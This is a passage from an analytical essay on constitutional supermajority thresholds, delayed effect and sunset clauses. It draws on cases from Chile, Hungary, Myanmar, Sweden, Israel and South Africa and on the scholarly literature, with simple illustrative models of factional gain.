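In Chile the threshold protected the old order only because the right had many voters. Pinochet won 43 per cent in the 1988 plebiscite. With that share of the seats in a fully elected, perfectly proportional Congress, the right could have blocked anything that needed three fifths or two thirds, and would have been on the edge of blocking a four-sevenths law. With 30 per cent of the seats it could have blocked none of them, and it held an even smaller share in the constitutional convention of 2021.

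Hungary's thresholds never stopped an opposition majority, because Fidesz kept winning elections until 2026. The best evidence that they could have stopped one comes from that year, when Tisza won enough seats to meet them. Fidesz's president, judges and university foundations were all still in place when Tisza took office, and none of them stopped the Seventeenth Amendment. With 132 seats, too few for a supermajority, Tisza would have faced the same officials and foundations and could not have passed it. But a landslide also discourages officials from resisting, so the two cases differ in more than seat count.

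In Thailand the threshold decided individual votes, but the courts could have reached similar results. If Pita had become prime minister in 2023, the Constitutional Court could still have dissolved his party, as it did the following year. It also removed two Pheu Thai prime ministers, in 2024 and 2025, and neither removal required senators' votes.

### Do difficult amendment rules reduce amendments?

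Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, compared 790 current and past constitutions to see whether difficult rules usually prevent change. Features of the amendment procedure never had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended, and the estimated effects were often the opposite of what one would expect. They conclude that the rules matter less than a country's "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable.

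Ginsburg and Melton had no surveys of these attitudes, so they measured culture by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. They also found that scholars' existing indexes of amendment difficulty correlated weakly, with only three pairs above 0.5. Their result could therefore mean that the rules hardly matter, or that nobody had yet measured them well.

In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) argues for the second explanation. He built an index for 94 democracies by adding up the share of votes required at each stage of an amendment. In Greece, for example, one parliament has to approve an amendment by three fifths and the next by a simple majority, so the basic score is 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10. A referendum adds another 0.50. He makes small adjustments for details such as delays and alternative procedures, and gives a two-chamber legislature a higher score if the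 parties' strengths differ between the chambers.

The scores ranged from 0.5 to 1.51. Countries with more difficult rules amended less often, with a standardised coefficient of −0.335 (p = 0.0003). A country one standard deviation above average in difficulty therefore tended to be about a third of a standard deviation below average in amendments. The relationship is statistically significant but loose, since difficulty explains about 11 per cent of the variation in amendments (the square of the coefficient in a regression with a single explanatory variable).

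Tsebelis expects only a loose fit between how difficult a constitution is to amend and how often it is amended. A difficult procedure prevents amendments, but politicians with an easy one may still leave a constitution they like alone. Amendment rates should therefore vary widely among countries with easy rules and be low in all countries with difficult ones. He tested this with a model that predicts the spread of amendment rates as well as their average, and he asked country experts to rate how important each amendment was. The model fitted better than one in which the rules had no effect, and its advantage was clearer for important amendments than for all amendments together.

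The two studies disagree for three main reasons:

- **Countries.** Ginsburg and Melton include dictatorships, which may ignore their own amendment rules. Tsebelis counts only democracies, and only their democratic years.
- **Culture.** Ginsburg and Melton control for the amendment rate under the previous constitution. Tsebelis objects that this is largely an earlier value of the thing they want to explain, which makes culture look stronger and the rules weaker. Countries also often keep their amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so the earlier rate may partly reflect the same rule.
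- **Amendments.** Ginsburg and Melton give a minor correction the same weight as a change of regime, whereas Tsebelis also analyses important amendments separately.

Tsebelis has the better argument for democracies, but he does not show that culture is irrelevant. A country that dislikes constitutional change may both make its constitution hard to amend and rarely try to amend it, and his regression would attribute the whole difference in amendment frequency to the rule. His data also cover only constitutions in force in 2013, so they leave out any that countries had already replaced because they were too rigid.

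Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, avoid the circularity by using separate measures of national culture, for up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries. They find more amendments in individualistic societies and in those that plan for the long term, and fewer in those that avoid uncertainty. It is not obvious how such broad traits would affect a vote on appointed senators.

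Mussel's dissertation, *Consensus or Deadlock at the Last Gate*, comes closer to the Hungarian and Chilean experience. He argues that the number of actors with a veto depends on how the decision rule interacts with the party system. Under a two-thirds rule, for example, the opposition has a veto if the largest party holds 60 per cent of the seats but not if it holds 68.

None of these studies directly tests whether thresholds preserve a captured order. They count amendments that passed, not reforms that a minority blocked, and Tsebelis's index doesn't account for appointed members. The index would give Myanmar's more difficult amendment procedure a basic score of about 1.25, well below the highest score among the democracies. Yet Myanmar's elected members could not have amended the constitution even if they had all agreed.

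### Myanmar's missing vote

Myanmar's military government began drafting a constitution in 2003 and declared in 2008 that 94 per cent of voters had approved it, in a referendum that many foreign governments considered fraudulent. According to the US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Burma's Military Blocks Constitutional Amendments* (2020), the commander-in-chief appoints 110 of the 440 members of the lower house and 56 of the 224 members of the upper house. The total is 166 of 664, exactly a quarter.

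An amendment needs the votes of more than 75 per cent of all members. Three quarters of the 664 members is 498, so an amendment needs 499 votes, one more than the number of elected members. If the threshold had been "at least 75 per cent", the elected members could have overruled the army by voting unanimously. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar Democracy's Dead End* (2020) calls this combination a "calculated Catch-22". For some parts of the constitution, according to International IDEA's *Looking back at the Myanmar Constitution amendment process*, more than half of all eligible voters must then approve the change in a referendum, so not voting has the same effect as voting against.

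Parliament first voted on the threshold in June 2015. *Myanmar Lawmakers Vote Down Key Charter Amendment on Military Veto* (2015) reports that a proposal to lower it to 70 per cent won 66.55 per cent of the votes and failed. Even under a 70 per cent rule, an amendment opposed by the army's members would have needed 465 votes in a full parliament, or 93 per cent of the elected members.

Later that year the National League for Democracy (NLD), led by Aung San Suu Kyi, won a large majority. The constitution barred her from the presidency because her late husband and her children were British. In 2016 her party got around the ban by passing an ordinary law that created the post of state counsellor, similar to a prime minister. She led the government from that post, even though the army's veto had kept the ban in the constitution.

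The NLD put 114 amendments to a vote in March 2020. They would have reduced the army's share of seats in steps to 5 per cent, ended the commander-in-chief's right to take power in an emergency and removed the immunity of past juntas. San Yamin Aung (2020), in *The Untouchable Articles in Myanmar's Constitution*, counts only four minor changes that passed, including new wording for disabled officers, while International IDEA counts three.

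The proposal to remove the army's veto received 414 votes. Parliament had 654 members at the time, according to Myanmar Digital Newspaper (2020), so an amendment needed 491. If the army held its full 166 seats and all its members were opposed, the 414 votes came from 85 per cent of the 488 elected members. The same votes would have produced these results under other rules:

| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 414 votes |
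|---|---|---|
| More than 75% of all members (actual rule) | 491 | 77 short |
| 70% of all members (the 2015 proposal) | 458 | 44 short |
| Two thirds of all members | 436 | 22 short |
| Three fifths of all members | 393 | 21 to spare |
| More than 75% of elected members | 367 | 47 to spare |
| Two thirds of elected members (the NLD's proposal) | 326 | 88 to spare |

The appointed members mattered more than the unusually high 75 per cent threshold. The reform would have failed even under an ordinary two-thirds rule with them in parliament, and would have passed under the 75 per cent rule without them.

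The vote also shows that a majority of elected members can fall short of a national consensus. The committee that prepared the amendments received more than 3,000 proposals and approved only the NLD's 114. Ethnic minority parties wanted more power for their regions, but the NLD did not let parliament vote on their main proposals. A fair amendment rule might have given these parties some leverage over the NLD, but the actual rule gave that leverage to the army.

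### The coup of 2021

In November 2020 the NLD won more than 80 per cent of the contested seats. The army alleged fraud and seized power on 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet. It detained the president and Aung San Suu Kyi. A vice-president the army had nominated became acting president, declared a state of emergency and handed power to the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

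The election did not weaken the army's veto, so the generals did not need a coup to protect the constitution. They must have wanted something the threshold could not give them, perhaps control of day-to-day government or security for their own careers. A blocking minority can keep old rules in force, but it cannot make laws, appoint most ministers or win an election.

The veto did help the army present the coup as constitutional. The emergency powers the army invoked were among the provisions that the NLD had tried to change ten months earlier. But those powers depended on a presidential declaration, which the army obtained only by detaining the elected president. It had also seized power in 1962 and 1988 without any such provision, so the lack of one would probably not have stopped it in 2021.

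The coup also damaged the constitution that protected the army. At the end of March 2021, a committee of ousted legislators declared the constitution abolished, and many of their supporters took up arms. The army's legal immunity and reserved seats, which had depended on its opponents' willingness to work within the constitution, then depended mostly on force. Almost five years later, the party allied with the army won a huge majority in the first phase of an election organised by the junta.

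Myanmar offers only limited support for Valenzuela's claim that such arrangements need the threat of a coup. The threat existed throughout, so nobody can tell whether the NLD would have respected the 75 per cent rule without it. The coup does show that those who write a supermajority rule may abandon the system it protects when that system no longer serves them well enough.

### Replacing formal power with informal power

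An elite that loses its legal veto may find another way to get what it wants. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) model this choice in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*. They distinguish formal power, which comes from political institutions such as the right to vote, from informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. Elites can use informal power to bribe officials, capture parties or hire armed men.

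In their model, a small elite and a much larger group of citizens compete in every period. The stronger side decides how the economy works, for example whether landowners may hold down wages, and whether the country will be a democracy in the next period. Each member of the elite gains far more from winning than each citizen does, because fewer people share the gains, so only the elite invests in informal power. The citizens' strength varies by chance with how well they organise, and democracy adds a fixed amount to it.

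Let M be the size of the elite, k the amount of power that one unit of spending buys, and d the advantage that democracy gives the citizens. Each member keeps spending until one more unit would bring only one unit of expected benefit. If k is the same in both systems, this happens at the same chance of winning in both. Spending per member is therefore:

spending in democracy = spending in dictatorship + d/(kM)

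Suppose 100 landowners each spend 3 units under a dictatorship, and each unit buys one unit of power. Democracy then adds 50 units to the citizens' power, and each landowner now spends 3.5 units. The landowners' combined power rises from 300 to 350, which cancels the citizens' gain, so the chance of low-wage policies stays the same.

Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, freed slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept a low-wage plantation economy through intimidation, lynching, restrictions on workers' movement and later the removal of voting rights.

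In the model, a moderate increase in the citizens' democratic advantage can make elite control more likely, because the elite has more reason to fight for a return to dictatorship. A large enough increase can make the elite give up, and democracy then becomes permanent. In another version, the elite finds it easier to influence economic policy than to overthrow democracy. Democracy may then last a long time while serving the elite, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call "captured democracy".

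The complete offset depends on strong assumptions. If money buys less influence in a democracy than in a dictatorship, the elite makes up only part of its loss. The offset is also no longer exact if each further unit of influence costs more than the last. A partial offset is therefore more believable. To limit it, Acemoglu and Robinson suggest combining political reform with measures that reduce what the elite can gain from control or make informal power less effective, such as stopping local violence and the capture of parties.

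The model makes the effect of thresholds harder to judge. If policy stays the same after a country abolishes a threshold, the rule may have been irrelevant, or its beneficiaries may have paid for lobbyists, newspapers and party campaigns to keep the same policies. In the second case, the rule had saved them money. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare the elite's political spending before and after the change, but much of it is secret.

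Albertus and Menaldo expect the reverse, that departing elites write legal protections to replace informal power that will fade. The two accounts are compatible if elites must keep spending to maintain informal power but can keep a constitutional veto at little cost.

But the model leaves out that a supermajority rule can also make informal power more effective. In a chamber of 200, an industry that wants to block a bill needs 100 friendly members under majority rule but only 67 under a two-thirds rule. The threshold and the industry's money strengthen each other, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the veto came from each. If the threshold were abolished, the industry would still have influence, but it would have to win over 33 more members to keep its veto.

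## Can delayed effect separate protective from self-serving rules?

A faction that writes a supermajority threshold for its own benefit usually knows which laws it wants to keep and whom the threshold will hurt. Delayed effect is meant to make this harder to predict by applying the rule only after a set time or a later election. The delay can restrain a faction that thinks it may lose power, but it has little effect on one that is confident of staying. It can also slow both the capture of a state and its repair afterward.

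### Vermeule's theory

*Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (Vermeule, 2001) defines a veil-of-ignorance rule as one that suppresses self-interested decisions by making decision-makers uncertain who will gain and who will lose. The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing who they would be in the resulting society. Politicians know who they are, so constitutions mostly leave them unsure which side a decision will favour.

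The separation of powers also restrains self-interest, but it does so by setting rival institutions against each other, without changing politicians' motives. A conflict-of-interest rule makes it certain that the decision-maker will not benefit. In 1791, for example, the members of France's Constituent Assembly barred themselves from the first legislature under the constitution they were writing, so they had no personal reason to give it too much power. A veil rule would have left them unsure whether they would sit in that legislature.

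Vermeule examines four techniques for creating this uncertainty:

| Technique | Why it creates uncertainty | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectivity | A law covers only future acts, so legislators do not yet know who will break it | The ban on retroactive criminal laws |
| Generality | A law covers everyone in a category, which might include legislators or their friends | The ban on laws that punish named people |
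| Durability | A decision is hard to reverse, so it may still apply when its authors' position has changed | The difficult procedure for amending the constitution |
| Delay | A decision applies only later, when its authors' position may have changed | The Twenty-Seventh Amendment, on congressional pay |

Generality and prospectivity are each insufficient without the other. A law that punishes everyone who has ever stolen is general, but legislators can tell whether it would hurt them by checking whether they or their allies have stolen anything. Making a law prospective doesn't stop it from targeting one man, as a law against future thefts by anyone named Vermeule would.

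Durability is the technique closest to a supermajority threshold. Its defenders argue that the writers of a rule that is hard to repeal must consider a distant future in which it may work against them. Vermeule is sceptical because politicians usually have a good idea of what a rule will do in the next few years, and they care more about those years than about a remote future they cannot predict. They may also expect their successors to find a way around the rule, in which case they would gain nothing from moderation now. These objections seriously weaken the argument that high thresholds make constitution-writers impartial.

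Delayed effect discourages self-serving rules because a rule then applies only in years when the politicians who wrote it already find their interests hard to foresee. For this to work, the delay has to run from the adoption of each rule rather than end on a fixed date. The US constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, but Congress passed its ban in 1807, when everyone could see who would gain and who would lose.

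Vermeule admits that veil rules have two general drawbacks. The first is that lawmakers may lack information. If every law had to wait ten years to take effect, a country would live under laws written by people who knew nothing about its present problems. The second is a loss of what the American founders called energy. Politicians often act because they hope to gain, so a rule that removes that hope will also prevent some useful decisions. He thinks this helps explain why the US constitution places most of its veil rules on Congress, which the founders thought too active, and very few on the president, whom they wanted to be vigorous. He offers this as an interpretation of the constitution, and accepts that someone designing one today might prefer the opposite.

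### Pay, term limits and intervening elections

Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which James Madison introduced in 1789 and the states finished ratifying in 1992, a law that changes the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election. Voters can punish members for raising their own pay, but this does little to deter members who already expect to lose their seats. Without the amendment, those members would have good reason to take an immediate rise. The delay weakens that incentive because the money may go to the rivals who replace them.

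Members with safe seats can still expect to collect the pay rise they vote for. As Vermeule points out, a stricter rule would deny it to everyone who had voted for it. The delay also may not be the main restraint on pay rises. Every year since 2010, Congress has refused an automatic cost-of-living increase that the amendment would have let it accept, probably because members feared the voters.

The Emoluments Clause applies a similar delay to jobs. If Congress creates a federal office or raises its pay, no sitting member may take that office until the term for which he was elected has ended. A president who promises a legislator such a job in exchange for a vote can therefore deliver it only after the next election, when the legislator may have lost his seat and the president may have left the White House. Congress has sometimes tried to get around the clause by cutting the salary back to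 its earlier level, and lawyers dispute whether that is constitutional.

The Twenty-Second Amendment, which took effect in 1951, prevents anyone from being elected president more than twice. It exempted whoever held the office when Congress proposed it in 1947, which meant Harry Truman, a Democrat. The Republicans who controlled that Congress had recently lost four presidential elections in a row to Franklin Roosevelt, another Democrat. By exempting Truman, they gave up the chance to use the limit against their current opponent. The first president it stopped from running again was a Republican, Dwight Eisenhower.

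The same exemption would be much less reassuring if the president's own party had written it, because the president would be limiting everyone else while giving up nothing.

Several Nordic countries require an election between two votes on a constitutional amendment. In Sweden, the parliament (the Riksdag) must approve identical wording before and after a general election. This is stronger than delay alone because the amendment fails unless the new parliament approves it, whereas an American pay law takes effect after the election unless somebody repeals it. The official explanation, in the Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision*, is that the procedure protects democracy by allowing time to reflect and consider the consequences. It does not mention self-interest, but a party that wants to rig the rules also has to find a majority again after the election.

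When voters elect a new parliament, they also vote on the pending amendment in a referendum if a third of the Riksdag's members demand it. According to ConstitutionNet's *Defending Democracy*, no such referendum has ever taken place.

Sweden has been reconsidering whether requiring an election between two votes protects its constitution well enough. Both votes have required only a simple majority, so a party or coalition that wins two elections in a row can change any part of the constitution. An official inquiry, concerned about the decline of democracy elsewhere in Europe, proposed that the second vote should require two thirds of all members, or 233 of 349. The Riksdag approved this proposal for the first time before the election of September 2026. The Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om stärkt skydd för demokratin* (2026) reports that the new parliament's constitutional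 committee recommended the second approval in October, with the change to take effect on 1 April 2027. Only the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party, dissented.

### How much does delay take away? An illustration

A simple model with invented numbers shows when delay removes the motive for a biased rule. Suppose a faction in power keeps it at each election with probability r, and never returns once it has lost. It can write a rule that is worth G to whoever holds power and costs the other side G. If the rule starts immediately, the faction gains G. If the rule starts after k elections, the faction will still be in power with probability r^k, and its expected gain is:

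expected gain = G × r^k − G × (1 − r^k) = G(2r^k − 1)

| Chance of keeping power at each election | Gain after 1 election | After 2 | After 3 | Elections needed to make the gain negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.50G | −0.75G | 2 |
| 0.7 | +0.40G | −0.02G | −0.31G | 2 |
| 0.9 | +0.80G | +0.62G | +0.46G | 7 |
| 0.98 | +0.96G | +0.92G | +0.88G | 35 |

For a faction with a 70 per cent chance of winning each election, a delay of two elections removes the entire gain from a biased rule, and a delay of three makes the rule a bad bet. A faction with a 98 per cent chance keeps almost nine tenths of the gain after three elections. With an election every four years, the delay would have to last 140 years to deter it. Delay therefore restrains factions that expect to lose but has little effect on confident factions, which are usually more dangerous.

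The model also shows why Vermeule trusts delay more than durability. Suppose the rule is worth G in each of four terms, and r is 0.7. If the rule starts at once, the expected gains are G, 0.40G, −0.02G and −0.31G, which total about 1.07G. The immediate gain outweighs the later expected losses, even though the rule-makers care about the future as much as the present. If the first two terms are exempt, only the last two figures count, and the total is −0.33G.

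Other assumptions change the numbers more than the pattern. If a faction loses three times as much on the wrong side of the rule as it gains on the right side, a delay of one election deters the 70 per cent faction, but the 98 per cent faction still expects to gain after a delay of fourteen. If a faction that has lost power can win it back, delay is a weaker deterrent. Suppose its chance of returning at each election is 1 − r, the same as its chance of losing when it is in power. The expected gain from a biased rule is then G(2r − 1)^k, which for r = 0.7 falls to 0.16G after two elections and 0.06G after three but never becomes negative.

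The least realistic assumption is that r stays the same during the wait. A government waiting for one biased rule to take effect can use the time to improve its chances in other ways, such as redrawing districts or weakening unions that support its opponents. Delay works best if it also covers those measures, but many of them are ordinary policies that no constitution could reasonably postpone.

### Chile's timetable

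Chile's military regime wrote a constitution in 1980 that scheduled a plebiscite on its own rule for eight years later, and the regime lost that vote. In *Constitutionalism and dictatorship*, Barros (2002) uses Chile to challenge the common belief that autocratic regimes cannot limit their power through institutions they create. He argues that the institutions the armed forces designed did constrain them. Pinochet's departure is good evidence for this, since he left office by the procedure in his own constitution.

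The Chilean case is weaker evidence that delay makes people write fairer rules. Pinochet and his advisers were confident of winning, so they put r close to 1 and the distant date gave them little reason to moderate the text. They lost power in the plebiscite because their estimate was wrong, which was fortunate for Chile, but constitutional designers can hardly rely on such mistakes.

The thresholds and appointed senators also protected the regime against defeat, since they would help its side in opposition. In the model, a rule favours whoever holds power, but Chile's thresholds favoured whoever wanted to keep the existing laws. The junta knew that this would be its own side whatever the voters decided. Uncertainty about the next election doesn't hide who will benefit from a rule of this kind.

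Delay even helped the regime, because the thresholds took effect only when the junta was leaving and so did not bind it while it governed. Delayed effect may therefore restrain rule-makers who write themselves an advantage, but not those who write limits on whoever holds power.

The fixed date also created a problem after the plebiscite because the junta, like the American Congress in 1807, knew exactly who would gain and lose from the laws it passed. According to *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, the Christian Democrats and National Renovation each published proposals for constitutional reform within days, and by late December 1988 the new interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, had announced talks with the parties. But the junta could still make laws alone until the handover, and it passed an education law at the last minute.

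Delaying the education law's start would not have solved this, because the law would have taken effect a few years later with the same four-sevenths threshold for repeal. A second vote after an election, as in Sweden, would have worked much better. The law would have needed the approval of the Congress elected in December 1989, where Aylwin's coalition had a majority in the lower house and could have rejected it.

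### Hungary's term limits

Hungary's eight-year limit on prime ministers, adopted in June 2026, was certain from the start to exclude Viktor Orbán because it counts past service, including non-consecutive terms, as Debrecen Sun's *Parliament votes* (2026) explains. The government said that a prime minister's power "cannot be unlimited in time", as quoted in Cakirtekin's *Hungary limits prime minister's term to 8 years* (2026). That is a good reason for a limit, but counting only service from 2026 onward would also have served that purpose.

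Mediafax's *România caută prim-ministru, Ungaria limitează mandatul premierului* reports that the lawyer Zoltán Lomnici Jr. objected to the amendment as openly retroactive and personal, arguing that laws should be general and abstract. The wording is general, but the amendment has the same fault as the law against past thieves in Vermeule's example, because legislators could look up exactly whom it would catch before they voted. President Sulyok signed it because he could examine only whether parliament had followed the correct procedure, according to ma.hu's *Sulyok Tamás aláírta az alaptörvény tizenhatodik módosítását* (2026). For later prime ministers, starting with Péter Magyar, the limit works normally, and nobody can yet tell which party it will hurt most.

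Even if Hungary had copied the American exemption word for word, it would not have helped Orbán, because it protected the person in office, who in Hungary was Magyar. The exemption showed restraint by the Republicans of 1947 because it covered their opponent. Tisza could have shown the same restraint only by exempting Orbán.

The 12-year limit on members of parliament has no effect until the next election, so it formally has the kind of delay that Vermeule recommends. But it creates almost no uncertainty, because anyone could work out from the members' years of service in July 2026 that it would fall mainly on Fidesz. For a delay to conceal who will lose, the outcome must depend on events that have not happened yet.

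Tisza's defenders can reply that a government repairing a captured state has to aim at particular people and institutions, because the capture worked through them. This is a strong objection to delaying every amendment. Suppose Hungary had required parliament to pass each constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. Fidesz passed its constitution in 2011 and won two thirds of the seats again in 2014, so it would have lost only three years. Tisza would have had to wait for the 2030 election, and win two thirds of the seats again, before it could abolish the Budget Council's veto or dismiss a president whose term was due to end in 2029 anyway.

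Delayed effect would have been more useful against measures that Fidesz passed when it was about to lose, such as the December 2025 law that made it harder to suspend the president. If the second vote had covered cardinal laws as well as amendments, Tisza's majority could have rejected that law.

### Urgent dangers and known interests

The political theorist Jon Elster, whom Vermeule quotes, thinks delaying the start of new constitutions is utopian, because people usually demand them in a crisis, when waiting is "an unaffordable luxury". Sweden's recent emergency rules show the problem. They let the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, by a qualified majority, give the government special powers to issue regulations in a serious peacetime crisis, and withdraw those powers at any time. The Riksdag first approved the rules before the 2026 election and had to vote again on 11 November, with a proposed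 start on 1 January 2027 (the Riksdag's *Strengthened constitutional preparedness* describes the first vote). Sweden would have had to face any crisis in the meantime under the old rules.

A government might also misuse emergency powers. Johansson (2026), in *Ja till ändring av grundlagen*, reports criticism that the Swedish rules could allow future abuse of power. Sweden adopted its rules in advance, which is sensible if a country can foresee roughly what it will need. A faster procedure would cover unforeseen dangers, but a faction with enough votes to use it could call its own difficulties an emergency. Alternatively, urgent measures could take effect immediately and expire on a set date.

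Delay also does little when a party thinks it knows its future position. The Sweden Democrats complained that the proposed two-thirds rule would in practice give the Social Democrats, a large centre-left party, a veto over constitutional changes. *Bara SD röstade ja till folkomröstning*, an article on the partisan news site Fria Tider, reports that the Sweden Democrats' demand for a referendum needed 117 votes and won 70, all from their own members. The party evidently expected to want changes that others would block. The other parties may have supported the rule because they were uncertain about their future positions and any of them could one day need its protection, or because they expected to use it against the Sweden Democrats.

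Even when parties are truly uncertain about who will hold power, that uncertainty may not protect people outside the parties. On 11 November 2026 the Riksdag also voted 292 to 51 to give second approval to an amendment that allows laws to revoke the Swedish citizenship of dual nationals who obtained it on false grounds or committed crimes that seriously harmed the country's vital interests. According to UA.News' *Sweden approves citizenship amendment for dual nationals*, the September election had produced no clear result and a caretaker government was in office. No party could therefore be sure who would write the law that used the new power.

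The intervening election created about as much uncertainty as an election can, but only about who would govern. People with a single citizenship, whichever party they supported, knew that the amendment could not apply to them. Aida Samani of the human rights organisation Civil Rights Defenders objected that the amendment creates two types of citizenship, one secure and the other conditional. Economic interests can be just as predictable. A landowner may not know who will win the next two elections but still know that he would lose his estate under a land reform.

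## Do sunset clauses stop a faction from keeping its advantages?

Delayed effect makes a country wait for every rule it covers, even urgent ones. A sunset clause lets a rule start at once but ends it on a set date unless somebody renews it. Supporters then have to find the votes to keep the rule, instead of opponents having to find the votes to repeal it.

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) points out that a temporary law and a permanent law with the same wording differ only in what happens if nobody acts. Gersen thinks this difference is large in practice because it is almost certainly easier to block a repeal than to pass a new law. Elbridge Gerry made a similar point in the first US Congress, during a debate on import duties. He argued that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could prevent a later majority from repealing the law.

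A sunset clause helps opponents more in a constitution than in an ordinary law. Varol (2016), in *Constituciones temporales*, the Spanish translation of a 2014 article, defines a temporary constitutional provision as one that lapses on its expiry date unless its supporters renew it through the normal amendment procedure. In a chamber of 200 with a two-thirds rule, opponents need 134 votes to remove a permanent clause, but 67 members can end a temporary one by not voting to renew it.

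Labeling a constitution temporary does not shift the burden in this way. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 was meant to last until the German people freely adopted a constitution, but it had no expiry date and is still in force.

### Length, renewal majority and fallback

The effect of a sunset clause depends on how long the rule lasts, how many votes it takes to renew it, and what applies if renewal fails.

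Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to lapse after 19 years, his estimate of a generation. James Madison replied that the approach of each deadline would bring lobbying and instability. Varol recommends that most sunset clauses run for several years, long enough for emotions to settle after a crisis and for evidence to accumulate. A longer term makes opponents less willing to accept the rule and its expiry more disruptive. Gersen adds that if a law has ten years to run, the interests it affects will at first behave as if it were permanent.

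The fallback rule, which determines what happens if a law isn't renewed, gets less attention but can matter more. Suppose a chamber of 200 creates an independent commission to run elections for eight years. Renewal takes two thirds of all members, and if it fails, the old law revives and the interior minister runs elections again. A party with 67 seats expects to control the interior ministry, while the other 133 members all want to keep the commission. Because they are one vote short, the party can block renewal and have its own minister run elections, or demand half the seats on the commission in exchange for its votes, even though it has too few seats to pass a law doing either.

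| Legal basis of the commission | Smallest group that can end it |
|---|---|
| Permanent; repeal takes two thirds | 134 |
| Permanent; repeal takes a majority | 101 |
| Lapses unless a majority renews it | 100 |
| Lapses unless two thirds renew it | 67 |

If the fallback were a commission drawn by lot from retired judges, the party of 67 would have much less to gain by refusing. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model. Whether legislators renew a temporary law depends on the permanent policy that would apply if it expired, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy.

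A high renewal majority is therefore useful when the government loses power if renewal fails. South Africa's 1996 constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly extend a state of emergency once, but every later extension needs 60 per cent, or 240 of 400 members. A government with a narrow majority then has to convince some of its opponents that the emergency is real. The same requirement would be harmful if it applied to renewing an election commission.

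### Sunsets that help the people who write them

A faction can also choose an expiry date that suits itself. The American Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government. The Federalists, who controlled Congress and the presidency, set it to expire on 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began. This let them use the law during the election of 1800 without leaving it for their opponents to use against them if they lost.

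A faction can gain more from a biased rule if the rule expires. In the model of expected gain, a faction with a 70 per cent chance of winning each election gains about 1.07G from a rule that lasts four terms. If the rule lapses after two terms, the faction gains 1.40G, because the sunset removes the later terms, in which the rule would probably have hurt it. Delaying the rule's start would instead remove the early terms, when the faction knows it is in power.

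Israel shows how incumbents can keep a temporary advantage by repeatedly renewing it. An Israeli government falls if parliament does not pass its budget. In 2009 the government obtained a temporary amendment to the Basic Laws that make up the country's constitution. The amendment allowed one budget to cover two years, so the government had to pass a budget half as often. Governments extended or repeated the arrangement in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2016, although the chairman of parliament's finance committee had insisted in 2013 that there would be only annual budgets from 2015. They returned to a one-year budget for 2019, after a High Court ruling in September 2017.

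*Temporary Constitutional Amendments as a Means to Undermine the Democratic Order* (2018) calls this practice "abusive temporary constitutionalism" and argues that incumbents can use temporary amendments to entrench their power while avoiding public accountability and judicial review. The low majority needed for renewal made this easy. An Israeli coalition needs a majority to take office, and a stable one can usually find the votes to amend even the more rigid Basic Laws, so the people who benefited from the two-year budget could renew it themselves.

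Delaying when a rule took effect did not help much either. A 2014 amendment capped the number of ministers, starting with the next parliament. When that parliament met in 2015, the new government introduced a temporary provision to suspend the cap.

### How often do legislatures renew temporary laws?

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had expired, although critics often assume that legislatures renew such laws almost automatically. Temporary laws also became more common, rising from 3.49 per cent of all laws in the first Knesset to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth. According to Shomrim's *The political turmoil*, 100 of the 625 laws passed between 2015 and 2019 were temporary, as were 50 of the first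 74 passed by a later Knesset.

This is good evidence against the claim that temporary laws never end, but weaker evidence about laws that benefit a government. Many temporary laws deal with a single event, and nobody has a reason to renew them afterwards. By contrast, Israel has extended its state of emergency every year since the country was founded.

Gersen's American examples are also mixed. In March 2006, Congress renewed most of the expiring provisions of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law passed after the September 2001 attacks. But it let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, despite proposals to make it permanent.

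The evidence is more worrying for laws that restrict rights. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) cites case studies of counterterrorism laws that legislatures often extended without further deliberation. When such laws did end, it was often because political conditions had changed, which had little to do with the sunset clause.

Motsenok and colleagues also ran three survey experiments in Israel in 2016. In the first, 1,206 people read a proposal to let the security service use physical means of interrogation on Jewish Israeli terrorism suspects. The researchers varied how long the policy would last, from six months to permanently, and whether it was new or had already been in force for up to five years. Respondents were more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one, even without information about whether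 it had worked. In the experiments, people were also more willing to approve a temporary measure when the researchers presented it as a compromise.

Together these effects could let a government introduce a measure that people would have rejected as permanent, and then keep it. But the respondents were members of the public considering one policy, and legislators also face party discipline and lobbying. Kysar (2011) doubts another common argument for sunsets, that they give lawmakers better information when renewal comes up. Shomrim quotes a critic of an Israeli firearms provision who says that parliament renewed it repeatedly without anyone collecting data.

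### Five years in South Africa and in Thailand

South Africa is the most favourable case for using a sunset clause to end a departing regime's privileges. The National Party, which had built apartheid, wanted a lasting share of power before it accepted an election open to all races. In 1992 the Communist leader Joe Slovo, an ally of the African National Congress (ANC), proposed sharing power for a fixed period instead. The interim constitution of 1993 gave every party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly a proportionate share of cabinet posts, and every party with at least 80 the right to name a deputy president. These provisions were to last about five years.

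In the April 1994 election the ANC won 252 seats and the National Party won 82, just enough to name a deputy president. The two chambers of parliament then sat together as a constitutional assembly of 490 members, which had two years to write a permanent constitution. Passing the constitution required 327 votes, and the ANC had 312.

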